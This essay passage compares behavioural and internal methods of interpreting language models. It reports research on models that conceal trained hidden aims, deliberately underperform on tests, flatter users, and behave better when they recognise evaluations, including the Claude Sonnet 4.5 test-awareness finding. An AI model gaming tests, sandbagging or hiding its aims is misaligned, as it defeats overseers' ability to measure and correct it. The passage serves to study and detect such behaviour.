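At (2.1, 3.1) the formula gives 6.5, close to the true output of 6.51. At (4, 5) it gives 16 instead of 20. The formula is useful for small changes around one case, but it does not show that the network multiplies, or which part of the network to alter. Other top-down methods approximate the network's behaviour on all inputs, for example by training a decision tree to copy its answers. Even if the tree copied every answer, the network might reach those answers by different steps.

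"Bottom-up" methods start from a network's parts. In feature optimisation, researchers generate the image that most strongly activates a unit, which is how they found units that seem to detect curves. They can then increase or suppress a unit's activity. But a unit that responds to pointy ears may have no effect on whether the network answers "cat", and knowing about one unit isn't enough to predict how the whole network behaves.

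Budding and Zednik therefore recommend "cognitive models", psychological models that have to fit both the behaviour and its internal causes. They consider work on induction heads an early example. Researchers began with the ability to learn from examples in the prompt and worked out a procedure for part of it in a very small network. They then found heads that carried out this procedure in larger models and disabled them to check that the ability declined. Causal abstraction follows the same pattern with a more exact test.

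This seems to be the best general policy for finding out how a network works, since a model that fits both kinds of evidence has passed two tests. Budding and Zednik are less sure that it will work for large systems. Nobody can list the ways to predict the next word, though the ways to add three numbers are easy to list. There may also be no simple model that fits both kinds of evidence, as with GPT-2's gradual transition from separate numbers to a total.

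### When the evidence conflicts

When behavioural and internal evidence conflict, which one researchers should believe depends on the question they are trying to answer. A model's outputs establish what it did. If a model tells a user something false, the statement is still false even if a researcher finds no active feature for deception, though that finding may help show whether the model was deceiving the user.

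Interventions are better evidence than behaviour of how a model did something, because different procedures can produce the same behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku's statement that it had carried the 1 was behavioural evidence about its method, and Lindsey and colleagues were right to trust their tracing and interventions over it.

Internal evidence isn't always decisive, even about which procedure a network uses. A proposed mechanism must at least produce the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and the parts that DeepMind's team found in Chinchilla did this less well after a small change to the task. More than one procedure can also pass the same swap tests, and behaviour on new inputs may then show which one is wrong.

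The most important conflicts between behavioural and mechanistic evidence are about what a model will do in situations that nobody has tested. Researchers should find out which kind of evidence has made better predictions about similar situations, rather than trust one kind on principle. Several groups have begun to make this comparison.

### Judging interpretability by practical tasks

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers lowered the priority of their work on sparse autoencoders. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the end of that year, announced a broader change. The team would choose problems that matter for the safety of very capable AI, instead of seeking a complete account of how a network works. It would measure its progress on "proxy tasks", tasks with an objective result where success would be a reason to think that the real problem had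 become easier.

The team attributed the change partly to problems with sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt a model's activations from a few features, but could not say how accurate they had to be or how much a small improvement mattered. It learned more from practical tests. For example, the team had expected a classifier built on a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar inputs than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false.

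*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also recommends trying the simplest methods first. It lists prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and advises researchers to develop something more complicated only after these have failed. Prompting and reading a model's reasoning are behavioural methods, so this advice implies that mechanistic explanation is justified only if it does something they can't.

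A commenter on the post objected that nobody could have planned Newton's or Darwin's discoveries by asking how they would be useful within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from modest steps. Both may be right, because practical tasks measure usefulness, and an explanation can be true without yet being useful. A tool can also solve a practical problem although nobody understands why it works. DeepMind's standard is therefore sensible for choosing tools but poor for deciding whether an explanation is correct. Amodei notes, for example, that AI systems have become better at predicting the structure of DNA and protein data, but often in ways that give biologists no insight, which interpretability might help to supply.

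### Finding behaviour that a model conceals

Audits can compare the two approaches directly. Researchers train a model to have a hidden aim or habit, then ask investigators to find it. The investigators may use black-box tools, which need only the model's inputs and outputs, or white-box tools, which need access to its internal states. In 2025, Marks and colleagues had four teams with different access audit a model that secretly pursued high scores from its training process, and three found this aim. In a later exercise by Taylor and colleagues, some models deliberately did badly on tests, and investigators with only black-box access could not identify them. These results suggest that access to internal states helps. But four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill, and human investigators can't repeat an audit once they know the answer.

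Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, avoided both problems by replacing the human investigators with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained copies of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. They then trained every copy not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter form of training, which produced 56 models. The investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, and the audit succeeded if one of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the audit 16 times for each model with each set of tools.

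With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best three tools were all black-box:

- In text completion (58.0%), the model continues a piece of raw text instead of answering a user.
- In user sampling (53.2%), it writes what a user might say.
- In prefilling (51.6%), it has to continue a reply that somebody else has begun.

In each case, a second language model wrote varied prompts and collected the results. When the investigator used the same three techniques without this help, it did no better than with ordinary conversation.

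White-box tools helped with some models and hindered with others. The table shows how the average success rate changed when the investigator had one of five white-box tools, compared with ordinary conversation.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training not to confess | Change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| From conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
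| From documents | Stricter | −3.5 points |
| From conversations | Stricter | −3.8 points |

Extra information can mislead an investigator and make it less successful. When one white-box tool pushed the model's activations towards honesty, the model often reported faults it did not have. The investigator pursued these faults, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. Black-box tools can also mislead. When the investigator received summaries of a standard set of test conversations, it focused on their contents and succeeded in only 30.9% of audits.

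Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing particular laws. Ordinary conversation revealed this in 1 of 16 audits of one such model. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator identified the behaviour in 8 of 16, after seeing features related to regulation and criticism of government and then asking about AI policy. However, two of the black-box tools revealed it in 15 of 16.

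Black-box tools clearly performed better in this comparison, partly because of how Sheshadri and colleagues packaged them. The same three techniques went from useless to best when a second model wrote the prompts. The researchers had also filtered and refined the white-box tools, but better ways to present internal evidence might still change the ranking. In one audit, the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests, and a sparse autoencoder found closely related features for programming problems and their input formats. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

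The way researchers make these models may also favour black-box tools. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports audits of models with planted biases, in which black-box success correlated at 0.79 with how often a model's outputs stated its bias. Black-box tools may do well in benchmarks because the test models' outputs tend to reveal what the models have learned. The outputs of a model that developed a hidden aim during ordinary training might reveal less, though nobody knows how much less. On the hardest models in AuditBench, which were trained on conversations and received the stricter training, no tool of either kind beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

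### When a model explains itself falsely

If a model can accurately describe what it is doing, a tool that examines its internals may appear to work even though the investigator could have learned the same thing by asking the model. To rule this out, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 copies of a small language model to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model decided whether to violate a safety policy, based on ten facts such as the level of oversight and the estimated risk. The rule might be to say yes only if oversight was low, logging was off and the risk was above 70. A third of the models learned to give their true rule as the reason for their answer, another third learned to give a false rule based on other facts, and the rest learned no explanation.

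They put a limit on how much an internal tool could add. Let $D$ be the examples of the model's answers, $V$ its explanation, $W$ the tool's output, and $Y$ the model's answer to a new input $X$. If $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the given information, then

$$\mathrm{Acc}(D,V,W)-\mathrm{Acc}(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

where $I$ measures how much the tool's output reveals about the answer beyond what the examples, the explanation and the new input already reveal. If $I$ is 0.02, the tool can improve accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If the explanation already reveals the rule completely, $I$ is zero and the tool can't help at all.

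An investigator, again a language model, saw ten random examples of each model's answers and tried to predict 90 more. Guessing would get about half right. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for some of the tools.

| What the investigator had besides the examples | True explanation | No explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
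| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

Asking the model for an explanation worked best when the explanation was true and did slight harm when it wasn't. Relevance patching, which estimates how much each input contributed to the answer, helped whether the explanation was true, false or missing. It helped most when there were few examples, and with three instead of ten, it improved accuracy by about 10 points when the explanation was false or missing. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit, although they are meant to give a deeper understanding of the network.

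To find the reason, Zhong and colleagues checked what the tools' scores depended on in 80 of the models. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only 2% of the variation in scores from the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were the final one. Which fact it was accounted for 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. The logit lens was mostly detecting what the model represented about the input, whether or not the model used it, and probes have the same weakness.

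Relevance patching needs the network's weights, but it produces a list of which inputs mattered, the kind of result that Davies and Khakzar call behaviourist. Its success is therefore not quite a success for mechanistic explanation. An experimenter could get much of the same information by changing one fact at a time and checking whether the answer changes. Zhong and colleagues' design did not allow this because the ten examples were random, but they suggest letting the investigator choose inputs as a next step. This would test behavioural methods more fairly, since choosing what to vary is the main skill of an experimental psychologist.

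The test also covers only simple rules in a small model, so it can't show what circuit tracing will achieve elsewhere. But simple rules should be easier to find than what a large model learns by itself. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent try 78 variations over about 25 hours to find a better internal tool, and the agent improved on relevance patching by only one or two points.

### Steering a model and detecting concepts

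Tools can also be tested on control, because a tool that doesn't help anyone discover a behaviour might still help to change it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making two versions of Gemma, a Google model, bring a given concept into their answers. It tested 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each of the four layers studied. One way to introduce a concept is to ask for it in the prompt, which requires no knowledge of the network. Others are to retrain the model or add to its activations.

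A simple way to find what to add is difference-in-means. The researcher averages the model's activations over texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average over texts that don't:

$$w=\bar h_{\text{with}}-\bar h_{\text{without}}$$

Adding a multiple of $w$ to an activation $h$ should push the model towards the concept. The dot product of $h$ and $w$ gives a score for whether the concept is present, so $w$ can be used both to steer and to detect. A sparse autoencoder also supplies directions for both purposes, but finds them without labelled texts.

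Another language model scored each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it still followed the user's instruction, and whether it was fluent. Wu and colleagues combined the scores with the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f}$$

where $c$, $i$ and $f$ are the three scores, and the result is zero if any of them is zero. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while an answer that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the question gets nothing. This is a sensible way to measure control, because steering too strongly can ruin a model's answers.

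Prompting steered the models best, followed by retraining. Methods that read the activations, such as difference-in-means, detected concepts best. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. Wu and colleagues also introduced a method that learns one direction for both tasks from labelled examples, and it came close to the best methods on both.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute the result for sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled data to select and name the features, steering with those features worked nearly as well as a common form of retraining. So the features were better than the original comparison suggested, and much of the problem lay in choosing the right one. But a researcher who has labelled examples of a concept can also use difference-in-means, which is much simpler. The special attraction of sparse autoencoders is that they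 might reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, and a test that begins with a list of concepts doesn't measure whether they do.

For controlling a model, a behavioural method worked better when the aim was something the model would readily do if asked, such as mentioning a bridge. A prompt is less suitable for changing something the model does in response to the prompt itself, such as working out that it is being tested.

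### Models that recognise tests

Behavioural evidence rests on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. In 2025 Needham and colleagues reported that large language models often know when someone is evaluating them. If a model behaves better at such times, its test results will be too favourable. Let $d$ be how often it misbehaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and $r$ the share of tests it recognises. If it never misbehaves in a test it recognises, the measured rate of misbehaviour is

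$$m=(1-r)\,d$$

Suppose a model misbehaves 8% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises half of the tests, it will misbehave in 4% of them. If it recognises 99%, it will misbehave in 0.08%, and look safer than a model that misbehaves 1% of the time and recognises no tests. A lower score for a newer model could therefore mean that it behaves better, or only that it is better at spotting tests. This problem is worse than ordinary measurement error because running more tests of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

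According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

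This is the best example so far of researchers using internal access to do something that ordinary behavioural tests could not. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda emphasises that simple steering worked better here than more complicated methods. The team only needed to know which activity to subtract, not how the model recognised a test. So the case supports access to a network's internals more than it supports detailed mechanistic explanation. It also counts against Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim a few months earlier that interpretability had produced almost nothing useful, although the steering resembled the representation engineering they recommend.

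The 8% figure is still a behavioural measurement, made on an altered model. The true rate could be higher, because the steering removed only part of the awareness. It could also be lower, because steering can create behaviour the model would not otherwise show, as when the honesty tool in AuditBench produced false confessions. Subtracting an unrelated direction of the same size is a useful control. If misbehaviour rises just as much, the cause is probably the disturbance from steering rather than the loss of awareness.

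Reading activations without changing them doesn't fully avoid the problem either. Activations depend on the input, so if the model recognises the inputs as tests, researchers will see how it works during a test. A model that follows one procedure under observation and another in ordinary use would need a separate explanation for each. The weights are the same in both cases, but most interpretability methods need to run the model on inputs to show what the weights do.

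Behavioural researchers can respond by making tests more realistic or by studying ordinary use, and internal measurements can help. If a probe detects when a model represents an input as a test, researchers can compare the probe's readings in their tests with those in ordinary conversations, and discard the tests whose readings stand out. They would then be using internal evidence to decide which behavioural evidence to trust. However, the model might also represent an input as a test in some way that the probe misses.
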